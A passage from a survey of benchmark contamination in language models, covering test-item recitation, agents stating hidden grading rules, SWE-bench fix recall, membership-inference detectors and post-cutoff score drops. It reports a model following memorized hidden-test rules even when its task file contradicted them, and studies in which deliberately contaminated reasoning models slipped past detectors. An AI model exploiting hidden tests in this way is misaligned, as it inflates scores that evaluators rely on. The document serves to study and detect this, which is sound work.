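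Removing the recited items from all 20 tests, instead of marking them wrong, would give ERNIE an average of about 84 and keep it in first place. This probably corrects too little, because a model that has memorized 85% of a test file in order has very likely seen the rest. ERNIE's uncontaminated average is therefore probably between 68.55 and 84, and whether its ranking changes depends on the correction used. The evidence that test items were in ERNIE's training data does not depend on either correction.

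### Hidden-test recall in agents

AI agents are models that carry out tasks with tools, such as a command line. A benchmark for agents usually grades the result with hidden tests, which are programs the agent cannot see while it works. If the agent states a specific rule from those tests that its instructions do not contain, it may have learned the rule in training, because the tests are hidden only during the task. For example, Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of command-line tasks whose creators host its dataset and grading software online.

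Schaeffer and Räuker of R40 Research reported such behavior in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recounts that the model stated hidden grading rules in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule, which is hard to explain as a good guess about what the task required.

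The researchers behind *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the test in two ways, with one attempt per task. In the first, the agents worked normally. In the second, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning so that it went on to list its instructions. The table shows the number of tasks on which each model stated at least one apparent hidden rule:

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
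|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

The numbers for normal solving are small, but the gap is probably not due to chance. If each of the ten cases had been equally likely to come from either model, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time.

An automatic judge checked whether a statement matched a hidden rule and whether the rule was missing from the instructions. For normal solving, it also checked the output of the tools the agent had used so far. The judge could misclassify a sensible guess as a memory, so the researchers call the cases "candidates". In one case, K3.1 Pro was asked to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach and listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so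 the model could have learned them there rather than from the test.

A more convincing case comes from a task about measuring radioactivity in food. K3.1 Pro gave a physical reason for adding a correction to its calculation, then left the correction out, citing a prohibition that was not in its instructions. The uncorrected value still passed the hidden test.

Comparing the two models also helps to identify when the rules entered training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with further post-training, so the large increase probably arose during that stage. Moonshot could have included text from the hidden tests in the training data, or the model could have practiced on the tasks and learned the rules from its grades. Either would make the score unreliable, but a search of the training text would find only the first.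 Moonshot, like Baidu, does not appear to have replied publicly.

### Altered coding tasks

An evaluator can also change a familiar task and check whether the model adapts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found drops of 13 to 16 percentage points on altered coding tasks from MaxxBench. Lo and Lo created MaxxBench by adapting tasks from DeepSWE, an existing coding benchmark, for example to require lowercase filenames. They updated the reference solutions and hidden tests to match.

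The altered tasks may simply be harder. Testing this would require a control, a model that could not have seen the originals. If that model scored the same on both versions, the other models' scores more likely dropped because those models were familiar with the originals.

Kadam kept the problems the same and changed how models work on them, using techniques meant to make code cleaner, faster or safer. On HumanEval+, almost all of these techniques lowered the share of correct solutions for the two strongest models. The largest loss, 9.94 points, came from feeding a code analyzer's warnings back to the model. On problems from programming contests held after the models' cutoffs, no technique had a clear effect on correctness.

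One possible reason is that the extra instructions led the models away from memorized solutions. But the strongest models were already close to a perfect score on HumanEval+, so their scores had much more room to fall than to rise.

### Recalling fixes and file names from SWE-bench

In SWE-bench, the model receives a description of a bug and the project's code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI checked whether models had already learned the fixes. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, and a judge model rated how much they revealed.

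GPT-5 had the correct repair in front of it and could have given it away. OpenAI therefore used a second judge to check the questions in the strongest cases, and reviewed the examples it published by hand. It reports that every model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. The published examples differ in how much help the model had:

| Model | What the prompt contained | What the model reproduced |
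|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Task number only | Details of the description and the repair, including the file path and line numbers |
| GPT-5.2 | Task number and part of the description, about a missing username | The repair, including a check for a missing password |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task number and a short summary of the fault | The file, the function, a code comment and the lines that the repair removed |

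The Gemini example is the strongest evidence because the prompt gave no hint of the content. In the GPT-5.2 example, the hint revealed the username check but not the password check. The Opus 4.5 example is weaker evidence that the model saw the benchmark, because the lines the repair removed had been in the project's public code. A model could have learned them there without seeing the task or its solution.

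Naming the faulty file from the bug report alone is even weaker evidence. The report may mention the module or include an error message that points to the file, and a programmer who knows the project well can often guess which file it is. Some reports even include the complete fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an examination of 251 SWE-bench solutions written by a GPT-4 agent, which found this in 32.67% of cases.

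*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a test that controls how much help the model gets. Experts divide each fault report into pieces and reveal them one round at a time, from general to specific. The model gets the task number but cannot see the project's files. The test distinguishes between models that name only the right file or function, models that describe the logic of the repair, and models that reproduce the code or the hidden tests. A correct file name after one vague sentence is stronger evidence of memory than the same answer after the full report.

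An auditor also needs to know how often a model names the right file for faults outside the benchmark. If it does equally well on unpublished faults from the same projects, general knowledge of the code is enough to explain the result. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites a related comparison by Liang and colleagues, who found that models such as OpenAI's o3-mini repaired most of the benchmark's faults but did worse on faults from elsewhere. Memory could explain the gap, but so could harder faults or less familiar projects.

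Knowledge of a project's later history can help a model pass the hidden tests even if it has never seen the benchmark. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not explicitly ask for. While solving the task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. It could have learned that from Django's public release notes. Such knowledge is useful to a programmer, but it reveals part of the answer in this test.

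## Can membership inference tell whether a text was in the training data?

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. Most methods use the probabilities the model assigns to the text. For a single passage or test question, the published methods do little better than guessing when researchers compare training texts with unseen texts of the same kind and period. Methods that test a whole benchmark at once work better, but they depend on conditions that many benchmarks don't meet.

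### Scoring a detector with AUC

Researchers call a text a member if it was in the training data and a non-member otherwise. A detector gives each text a score, and texts that score above a chosen threshold count as members. A lower threshold catches more members but also causes more false alarms.

Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of members caught against the share of non-members wrongly flagged. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, if three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the member scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

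An auditor also needs to know how many members a detector catches when false alarms are rare. Suppose it catches 43% of members and wrongly flags 5% of non-members. If only 10 of 1,000 texts are members, it will flag about four of those 10 and about 50 texts that were never in the training data.

### The loss test and Min-K% Prob

The simplest detector, the loss test, treats a low loss as a sign of membership, but predictable text can also have a low loss even if the model never trained on it. Researchers have tried to correct for this by subtracting a second model's loss on the same text, dividing the loss by the text's compressed file size, or comparing the loss with the losses on slightly altered copies of the text.

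In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed a different correction, Min-K% Prob. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, such as an unusual name, and that training on the text would raise those probabilities. Their method takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log probabilities. A higher average suggests that the text was in the training data. They set k to 20 after trying several values.

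In this invented example, each text has ten tokens, so Min-K% Prob uses the two least likely:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Ten tokens at 0.3 | Eight at 0.6, two at 0.02 |
| Average log-probability of all tokens | −1.204 | −1.191 |
| Average of the lowest 20% | −1.204 | −3.912 |

The loss test rates the two texts as almost equally likely to be members, with B slightly ahead. Min-K% Prob rates A as clearly more likely, because B contains two words to which the model gave low probability.

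Shi and colleagues tested the method on five models with 2.8 to 66 billion parameters. Its average AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the loss test. Detection was easier with larger models and longer texts.

### WikiMIA and the date giveaway

To measure an AUC, researchers need texts whose membership they know, but most developers don't disclose their training data. Shi and colleagues used dates to infer membership. Their test set, WikiMIA, has 394 Wikipedia pages about events from 2023 onwards, which no model trained before 2023 could have seen. Another 394 event pages, from before 2017, are presumed to be members because most developers train on Wikipedia.

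The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to any model. A page about a 2023 event usually mentions 2023, while a page written before 2017 almost never does. A detector could therefore score well by separating old text from new.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well such differences alone separate members from non-members. They built "blind" classifiers, which use only the texts and never query a model. For WikiMIA, one classifier labeled a passage a member if the latest date in it was before 2023. It caught 52.3% of members with 5% false alarms, more than the best published detector. Another classifier, based on word counts, caught 94.7%.

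They found similar problems in seven other test sets. In the table, the percentage in the second column is the false-alarm rate at which they measured the share of members caught:

| Test set | Measure | Best published detector | Blind classifier | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% | 5% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.5 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.5 |
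| Temporal arXiv (research papers) | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 | 0.5 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one later month | Members caught at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% | 1% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | Members caught at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% | 1% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% | 1% |

Some of the margins are tiny, and most of the blind classifiers had the advantage of learning from labeled examples of members and non-members. But a classifier that never queries the model should do no better than guessing. When it does better, a detector's score on the same test set can't show whether the detector found traces of training or other differences between members and non-members.

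Matching members and non-members by hand is difficult. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained word-count classifiers to tell them apart in six test sets and got AUCs from about 0.60 for abstracts of research papers to 0.99 for WikiMIA. The most useful words for WikiMIA were years. The Project Gutenberg set matched members and non-members by original publication year, but the website had changed its standard introductory text over time, and the classifier could use that to tell when a book had gone online. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last 10% of each book, the AUC was still 0.89, partly because the older uploads contained more spellings such as "mediæval".

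### Results when the texts are alike

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five detectors on Pythia models of several sizes, using seven kinds of text. Pythia was trained on the Pile, whose creators had set aside a random portion for testing, so members and non-members could come from the same sources and periods. No AUC exceeded 0.6, except on code from GitHub.

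They then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, while the members still came from the Pile. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUCs were:

| Detector | Non-members from the same period | Newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Comparison with altered copies | 0.520 | 0.626 |
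| Loss minus a second model's loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The model and detectors were the same in both columns, so the improvement came from the choice of non-members.

Duan and colleagues give two reasons why membership inference is so hard with matched texts. First, developers usually train a model on each text only about once, among billions or trillions of other tokens, so a single text leaves little trace. Detection improved when the researchers tested models that had trained on the same data several times. Second, non-members often share wording with the training data. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared somewhere in that data, for example in quotations and stock phrases.

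The detectors also do badly on near-copies of training texts. Duan and colleagues took members and replaced single tokens with random ones. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of real non-members, the loss test flagged none of the altered members. This is a harsh test, because a random word makes any sentence more surprising. But even with replacements of similar meaning, it flagged only 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia texts at the same threshold. A detector of this kind would probably miss a reworded test question in the training data.

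### Dating a text without showing membership

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested the date explanation. They kept WikiMIA's newer pages but replaced the older ones with held-out Wikipedia text from the Pile. Pythia had trained on neither group, so a membership detector should have had an AUC of about 0.5. Min-K% Prob still reached about 0.7, close to its result on the original WikiMIA. When the researchers compared held-out Wikipedia text with actual training text from the same period, Min-K% Prob's AUC fell to about 0.5.

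The test measured whether the text was old or new. An older article is easier for a model to predict because the model has trained on many other texts about the same people and events. Yan and colleagues' test with company headlines relies on the same effect. Low loss on older text can therefore help date the training data without showing that the model trained on that particular text.

An auditor could easily make this mistake with a benchmark. Suppose a model has a lower loss on questions from 2024 than on new questions from late 2026. The older questions may have been in the training data, but the model may just be more familiar with their topics, software versions or style.

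A threshold based on newer text has the same problem. Shi and colleagues set one for GPT-3 using passages from 50 books the model was known to have memorized and 50 books first published in 2023. They applied it to 100 older copyrighted books and concluded that, for nearly 90 of them, more than half the passages had been in the training data. GPT-3 may well have trained on those books, but this threshold could also flag older books it never trained on.

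### Newer detectors and test sets

Researchers still use date-based test sets. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (*FiMMIA*, 2025) trained a classifier without model access on WikiMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA whose non-members date from after March 1, 2024. The classifier's AUC was 0.999, compared with 0.998 for the best published detector.

Two papers from 2026 also use the original WikiMIA, although both add MIMIR, the matched test set that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile. *Gap-K%* tests its detector on models from 2023, such as LLaMA-65B and Pythia-12B. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (September) adds StackMIAsub, a date-based set of questions and answers from Stack Exchange. In that paper's comparisons at a 5% false-alarm rate, Min-K% Prob caught only 14% to 20% of WikiMIA's members and 8% to 12% of StackMIAsub's,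 even with help from the dates.

MIMIR avoids the date problem, but it covers only models trained on the Pile. Outsiders have no comparable random split for current commercial models.

### Random held-out items

A benchmark's creator can provide matched texts by writing more questions than needed, publishing a random selection and keeping the rest private. The two groups then differ only by chance, so an auditor can compare a model's loss on them without differences in date skewing the result. Random selection produced well-matched groups in the Pile. When Meeus and colleagues applied their word-count classifier to texts from the Pile's training and test portions, the AUCs for seven kinds of text were all between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

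Later filtering can undo this. Duan and colleagues removed non-members that overlapped too much with the training data, to distinguish members from non-members more clearly. In the strictly filtered version of MIMIR, the word-count classifier's AUC rose to 0.78 for medical papers and 0.86 for GitHub code, because only unusual texts remained as non-members. Even with lighter filtering, it was 0.68 for GitHub. Many of Duan and colleagues' GitHub results are about that high, so their detectors' one apparent success may also come from differences between the texts.

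### Pooling weak signals

A signal too weak to classify a single text can still distinguish members from non-members as groups, if the groups are large enough. Suppose members score 0.18 standard deviations higher than non-members on average, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55. With 50 texts in each group, the expected difference between the group averages is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each, it is about four standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 20,000 tests.

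Maini and colleagues use this idea in a method called dataset inference. The owner of a collection supplies the texts that a developer may have used and similar texts that nobody has published, such as unused drafts of a book. The test then has three steps:

1. Calculate 52 membership scores for each text, including loss and Min-K% Prob.
2. On one half of the texts, fit a linear model that learns which scores separate the suspected texts from the private ones.
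3. Apply that model to the other half and test whether the two groups still differ on average.

The second step is necessary because no single score worked on every kind of text. With Pythia models and 1,000 texts per group, the method distinguished training texts from held-out texts in all 20 parts of the Pile tested, with p-values below 0.1. It gave no false positives when comparing two sets of held-out texts.

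The threshold of 0.1 is stricter than it sounds. The researchers combined the p-values from ten random splits with a formula whose result is never lower than the largest of the ten, so every split had to meet the threshold on its own.

The private texts must be very similar to the suspected ones, because pooling also magnifies irrelevant differences. For example, if the published questions had been through an extra round of editing, a test with 1,000 items could give a positive result because of the editing, even if the model had never trained on them. A benchmark creator who kept no questions private can't easily write matching ones years later.

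### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

Some benchmarks can be tested for contamination without private questions. If the order of the questions in the published file is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file will, on average, assign that order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. Oren, Meister and colleagues built a test on this principle in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023).

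They divide a benchmark into blocks of consecutive questions. For each block, they calculate the log-probability of the questions in their published order and subtract the average log-probability over many random orders:

block score = log-probability of published order − average log-probability of shuffled orders

Without contamination, the block scores should average zero. A t-test, a standard test of whether an average differs from zero, then gives a p-value.

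To check the method, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens, including known copies of several benchmarks. The training data contained ten copies of 1,000 questions from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and the method gave p = 1.96 × 10⁻¹¹ for them. Ranking the published order against shuffled ones, as in the canary-string test, would have required about 50 billion shuffles to reach a p-value that low.

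The test failed for benchmarks that appeared only once, with p-values from 0.156 to 0.478. Detection became reliable at around four copies. The test also requires the questions to appear together and in order. It should detect contamination in a model like ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which recited consecutive OpenBookQA items. It would miss a few questions quoted on a forum, or a benchmark the developer shuffled before training.

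Oren and colleagues then tested LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 XL on eight public benchmarks. The only strong result for a single benchmark was Mistral's p = 0.001 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They consider this borderline, because in several dozen comparisons one such value can arise by chance.

The order of examples in a real benchmark may not be arbitrary. MMLU has 57 subject tests, and Oren and colleagues excluded 14 because the method flagged them in models that could not have trained on them. The models were GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and BioMedLM, which its developers trained only on medical literature.

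*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the order test to multilingual benchmarks and reported p-values below 0.001 on several of them for the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. One benchmark, XQuAD, asks several questions about each passage, and keeping those questions together could make the published order easier for any model to predict. The test did not show contamination in the Gemma base model, which counts against that explanation, but a control like BioMedLM would be more convincing. Creators of new benchmarks can avoid this problem by shuffling the questions before publication and saying that they did, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

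### N-gram coverage for models without token probabilities

All the methods described so far require token probabilities. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, use only a model's written answers. They give the model the first half of a text and ask it to continue, usually 50 times. For each continuation, they calculate the share of the real second half covered by matching word sequences of at least a set length. They then combine these shares into one score, for example by taking the highest. Unlike a recitation test, this method also counts partial matches.

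The AUC for GPT-4 was 0.84 on WikiMIA-24, which again compares old pages with new ones. Hallinan and colleagues also built a harder set from old and recent versions of the same articles, so both groups covered the same subjects. On this set, the AUC for GPT-4 fell to 0.57. Emelyanov and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.577 on the same set without querying any model, so GPT-4's result is not evidence that the method detected training.

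The results for two older models are more promising. GPT-3.5 Instruct and LLaMA-65B both reached 0.64, somewhat above what the texts alone reveal.

The method seemed to work better on fine-tuning data, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.85 for the TÜLU family of models. The simple loss test did even better, reaching 0.92 on the largest of the first TÜLU models. But the members came from instruction datasets that TÜLU's developers had used, and the non-members came from datasets they had rejected, so the two groups could differ in style or difficulty. Running the same test on the original LLaMA models, before this fine-tuning, would show how much of the result comes from such differences.

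### CoDeC and in-context examples

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) measures how adding examples to the prompt changes a model's predictions. If a benchmark is new to the model, seeing one question usually makes the next easier to predict, because the model picks up the format and vocabulary. An extra question helps little if the model has already memorized the benchmark, and it can disrupt that recall.

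CoDeC calculates each item's average log-probability twice, first alone and then after another random item from the same dataset. The score is the percentage of items whose log-probability is lower the second time. About 100 items are enough for a stable estimate, and the dataset's creator doesn't have to keep any questions private.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. Its AUC for distinguishing whole training datasets from unseen ones was 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-K% Prob and 0.757 for the loss test. But the unseen datasets all appeared after the models' cutoffs and included news and benchmarks, whereas the training datasets were collections such as parts of the Pile. So the high AUC doesn't show that CoDeC can distinguish similar datasets from the same period.

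Other results suggest that CoDeC detects familiarity with a type of text more than training on particular items. During the training of OLMo 7B, the scores for training datasets had nearly reached their final level after 10,000 of 477,000 steps (about 2%), when the model could not yet have seen most of the text in those datasets. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its score was also high for MMLU questions it had not seen.

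This makes CoDeC useful for finding models trained heavily on benchmark-style questions, including reworded ones. It can't show whether the test questions themselves were in the training data, and Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign rather than proof. Unseen datasets can reach 60% if their items are very varied, so they recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark.

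Across more than 40 recent models tested on widely used benchmarks, most CoDeC scores were well below the warning level, and the largest models generally had very low scores. A few models came close to the warning level or stood out from the others on particular benchmarks. A low score is some evidence against heavy specialization, but a large model could have seen the questions and still benefit from an extra example.

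### Weaker signals in reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models that had only been pretrained or lightly fine-tuned. Current reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, go through much more post-training. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (October 2025) tested ten detectors on reasoning models they had deliberately contaminated.

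Some detectors found the contamination at first, but all became less accurate after further training. The models' benchmark scores remained inflated, so the models had not simply forgotten the questions. When the researchers contaminated models that could already reason well, most detectors performed close to chance. Those models had also become more confident on similar unseen questions, so there was little difference in confidence to detect.

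Developing a reasoning model normally involves further training, so these signals could fade even if the developer isn't trying to hide anything. A negative result on the released model is therefore weak evidence that its training data was clean. Auditors should also test earlier versions of the model if they can get them.

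## Does a drop in scores after the cutoff show contamination?

A model that has memorized a benchmark's answers should do worse on new items that it can't have seen. Many evaluators therefore compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. They often treat a lower score on the later items, called post-cutoff decay, as a sign of contamination.

Comparing scores on items from before and after the cutoff requires only the model's answers and a benchmark that gives the date each item became public, so it works for commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. But scores can also drop because the later items are harder, and a contaminated model may show no drop at all.

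### Codeforces and Project Euler

In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest website, but none of ten recent ones. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a declared cutoff of September 2021, 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also used 837 problems from Project Euler, a site for mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. Neither model solved any of the 72 Project Euler problems from after the cutoff.

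The researchers also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. A widely copied problem is more likely to be in the training data many times, so popularity should help a model on problems from before the cutoff but not on later ones. They estimated this effect separately for the two periods, controlling for each problem's difficulty rating.

The table shows the results as odds ratios. The odds of passing a test are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, and the odds ratio is the factor that multiplies those odds when the logarithm of the number of GitHub mentions rises by one. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 1.045 would raise a 50% pass rate to about 51%.

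| Model and site | Before the cutoff (95% interval) | After the cutoff (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.045 (1.039–1.051) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | 1.025 (1.019–1.031) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.478 (1.206–1.749) | No problems solved |

This is better evidence than a drop alone, because it compares problems from the same period. If popular problems were easier than their ratings suggest, popularity should have helped after the cutoff too, but it didn't for GPT-4 on Codeforces. The result for GPT-3.5-Turbo is less clear, since the post-cutoff interval includes the pre-cutoff estimate of 1.025. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this model may have seen more text from after its cutoff.

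The intervals are probably too narrow because the analysis counts every test of a program as a separate trial, although tests of the same program tend to pass or fail together. The models also didn't recall the titles of popular problems any better than those of less popular ones, though one might expect them to if they had memorized the popular problems.

### Older and newer datasets

*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) compared whole datasets instead of single problems. It tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets, giving 192 model-dataset pairs. In 136 pairs, the dataset came out before the developer collected the model's training data, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards. When the dataset came out first, the models were significantly more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

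Scores could have dropped because the later datasets were harder. To check this, the researchers looked at how well smaller language models did after training on each task, and found no relationship between their performance and the dataset's year of release (R² = 0.001). But the 56 later pairs come from only seven datasets, so a few unusual datasets could have a large effect.

One of the seven, a set of central bank statements called FOMC, also shows that a release date can mislead. GPT-3 models did notably well on it even though it was released after their training data was collected. Its creators had tested GPT-3 models on the dataset before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used the data from those experiments to update the models.

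They describe the before-and-after comparison as having high recall but low precision, meaning that it should catch most contamination that raises scores but will also produce many false alarms. Later work has cast doubt on the claim of high recall.

### LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of programming problems labelled with their contest dates. It began with 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 on the websites AtCoder (267), LeetCode (235) and Codeforces (nine). To avoid contamination, an evaluator scores each model only on problems dated after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer doesn't declare a cutoff. The score is the average share of a model's programs that pass every test.

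Scores also dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published after certain dates. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model fell from about 60% on problems from May 2023 to about 0% on those from September, the month the model was released. GPT-4o did worse on problems from November 2023 onwards, just after its declared cutoff. Codestral, a Mistral model, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

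The difference in timing makes contamination a more convincing explanation. If LeetCode had made its contests harder in September 2023, both DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's scores would have fallen. Claude 3, Gemini Pro and Mistral Large showed no comparable drop in any month. In a later test on LiveCodeBench, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found significant drops for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their own cutoffs but not at other dates.

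Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable, so the models had not become worse at recent programming problems in general. But LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so a single month's score is imprecise.

Researchers now use the same comparison in other fields. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test built from medical cases, found that 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the full dataset. It attributes the drops to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

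*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o in four programming languages. After the cutoff, its pass rate fell by 19.2 percentage points in Java, to 32.8%, and by 14.2 points in Scala, to 21.6%. The pass rate stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data. If the later tasks were harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages, although OCaml and Haskell had less room to fall.

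### Model-written questions

*RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern using questions with exact answers, made from theorems in research papers. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on questions from 2025 papers, published after their cutoffs, than on questions from 2022 papers. The researchers suggest that the models were more familiar with current topics because they had trained on a lot of mathematics from shortly before their cutoffs.

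Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, first published in September 2025 and revised in 2026, checked whether this result holds more widely. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions from the theorems, each requiring more than five steps of reasoning. After filtering and manual checks, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained. The table shows how much the accuracy of eight models changed after their cutoffs, in percentage points:

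| Model | Cutoff | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | −5.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +4.1 | +2.5 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | −3.5 | +4.9 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +1.6 | +3.7 |

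The average change was +2.19 points, with a 95% interval from +0.61 to +3.78. Most of the increase came from physics, where the average was +3.6, compared with +0.8 in mathematics. The interval treats the 16 results as independent, but all the models answered the same questions. If the later questions were easier, most of the scores would have risen together. The results therefore show no general drop, but they are weak evidence that models do better after their cutoffs.

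The researchers can't fully explain the increase. They suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial results, which lead to easier questions.

### Fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers

Zhang, Dev and colleagues suspected that the models had seen many of the earlier papers but didn't recognize them once o4-mini had turned the theorems into questions. To test this, they removed five important terms from each paper's abstract and asked models to fill in the blanks. A second copy of o4-mini graded the answers. They ran the test on the papers from *RealMath* and on 400 of their own:

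| Papers | Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RealMath* | GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% | 30.0% | −3.8 |
| *RealMath* | Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1% | 42.9% | −5.3 |
| *RealMath* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.1% | 41.5% | −3.5 |
| *Test of Time* | o4-mini | 49.7% | 49.0% | −0.7 |
| *Test of Time* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.0% | 37.7% | −2.3 |
| *Test of Time* | Llama 4 Scout | 34.2% | 32.7% | −1.5 |

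All six scores fell, but the drops in the researchers' own set are small. That set has about 2,000 blanks, five per paper. Even if half of them came from each period, the standard error of the difference would be about two points, so none of the three drops is clearly distinguishable from chance.

The drops on the *RealMath* papers are larger, but memory of the abstracts isn't the only possible cause. Those papers come from two periods more than two years apart. Maini and colleagues found that older text can be easier for a model to predict even if the model never trained on it, and the same could be true of a missing term in an older abstract. That would conflict, though, with *RealMath*'s suggestion that models are more familiar with recent topics. Fill-in-the-blank questions on older and newer papers known to be absent from the training data would help show whether a paper's age alone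 affects the scores.

### Rewritten LiveCodeBench problems

The researchers also had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the names, setting and example values but keeping the solution method. For example, a problem about matching round brackets became the same problem with square brackets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop in scores after the cutoff on the original problems, but not on the rewritten ones.

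This result is evidence that contamination caused the original drop. If scores had dropped because the later problems required harder methods, the drop should have remained after the rewriting. However, the result is shown only as a graph, without margins of error, and the rewriting may have accidentally made some problems easier or harder.

A third test used multiple-choice questions about news events listed on Wikipedia. Rewriting the questions reduced the drop from 2.65 to 0.62 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 7.59 to 4.99 points for GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.04 points to a gain of 2.81. These results are harder to interpret because training can't give a model the answer to a question about an unpredictable event that happened later, so scores should drop sharply however the question is worded. The small drops suggest that the models could answer many of the questions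 by guessing or from general knowledge.

### Tracing answers to training documents

To look for a mechanism, Zhang, Dev and colleagues used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose training data is public. They chose 40 papers known to be in that data and wrote a fill-in-the-blank question and a reasoning question from each. They used influence functions to estimate which training documents most affected the model's probability of giving the right answer.

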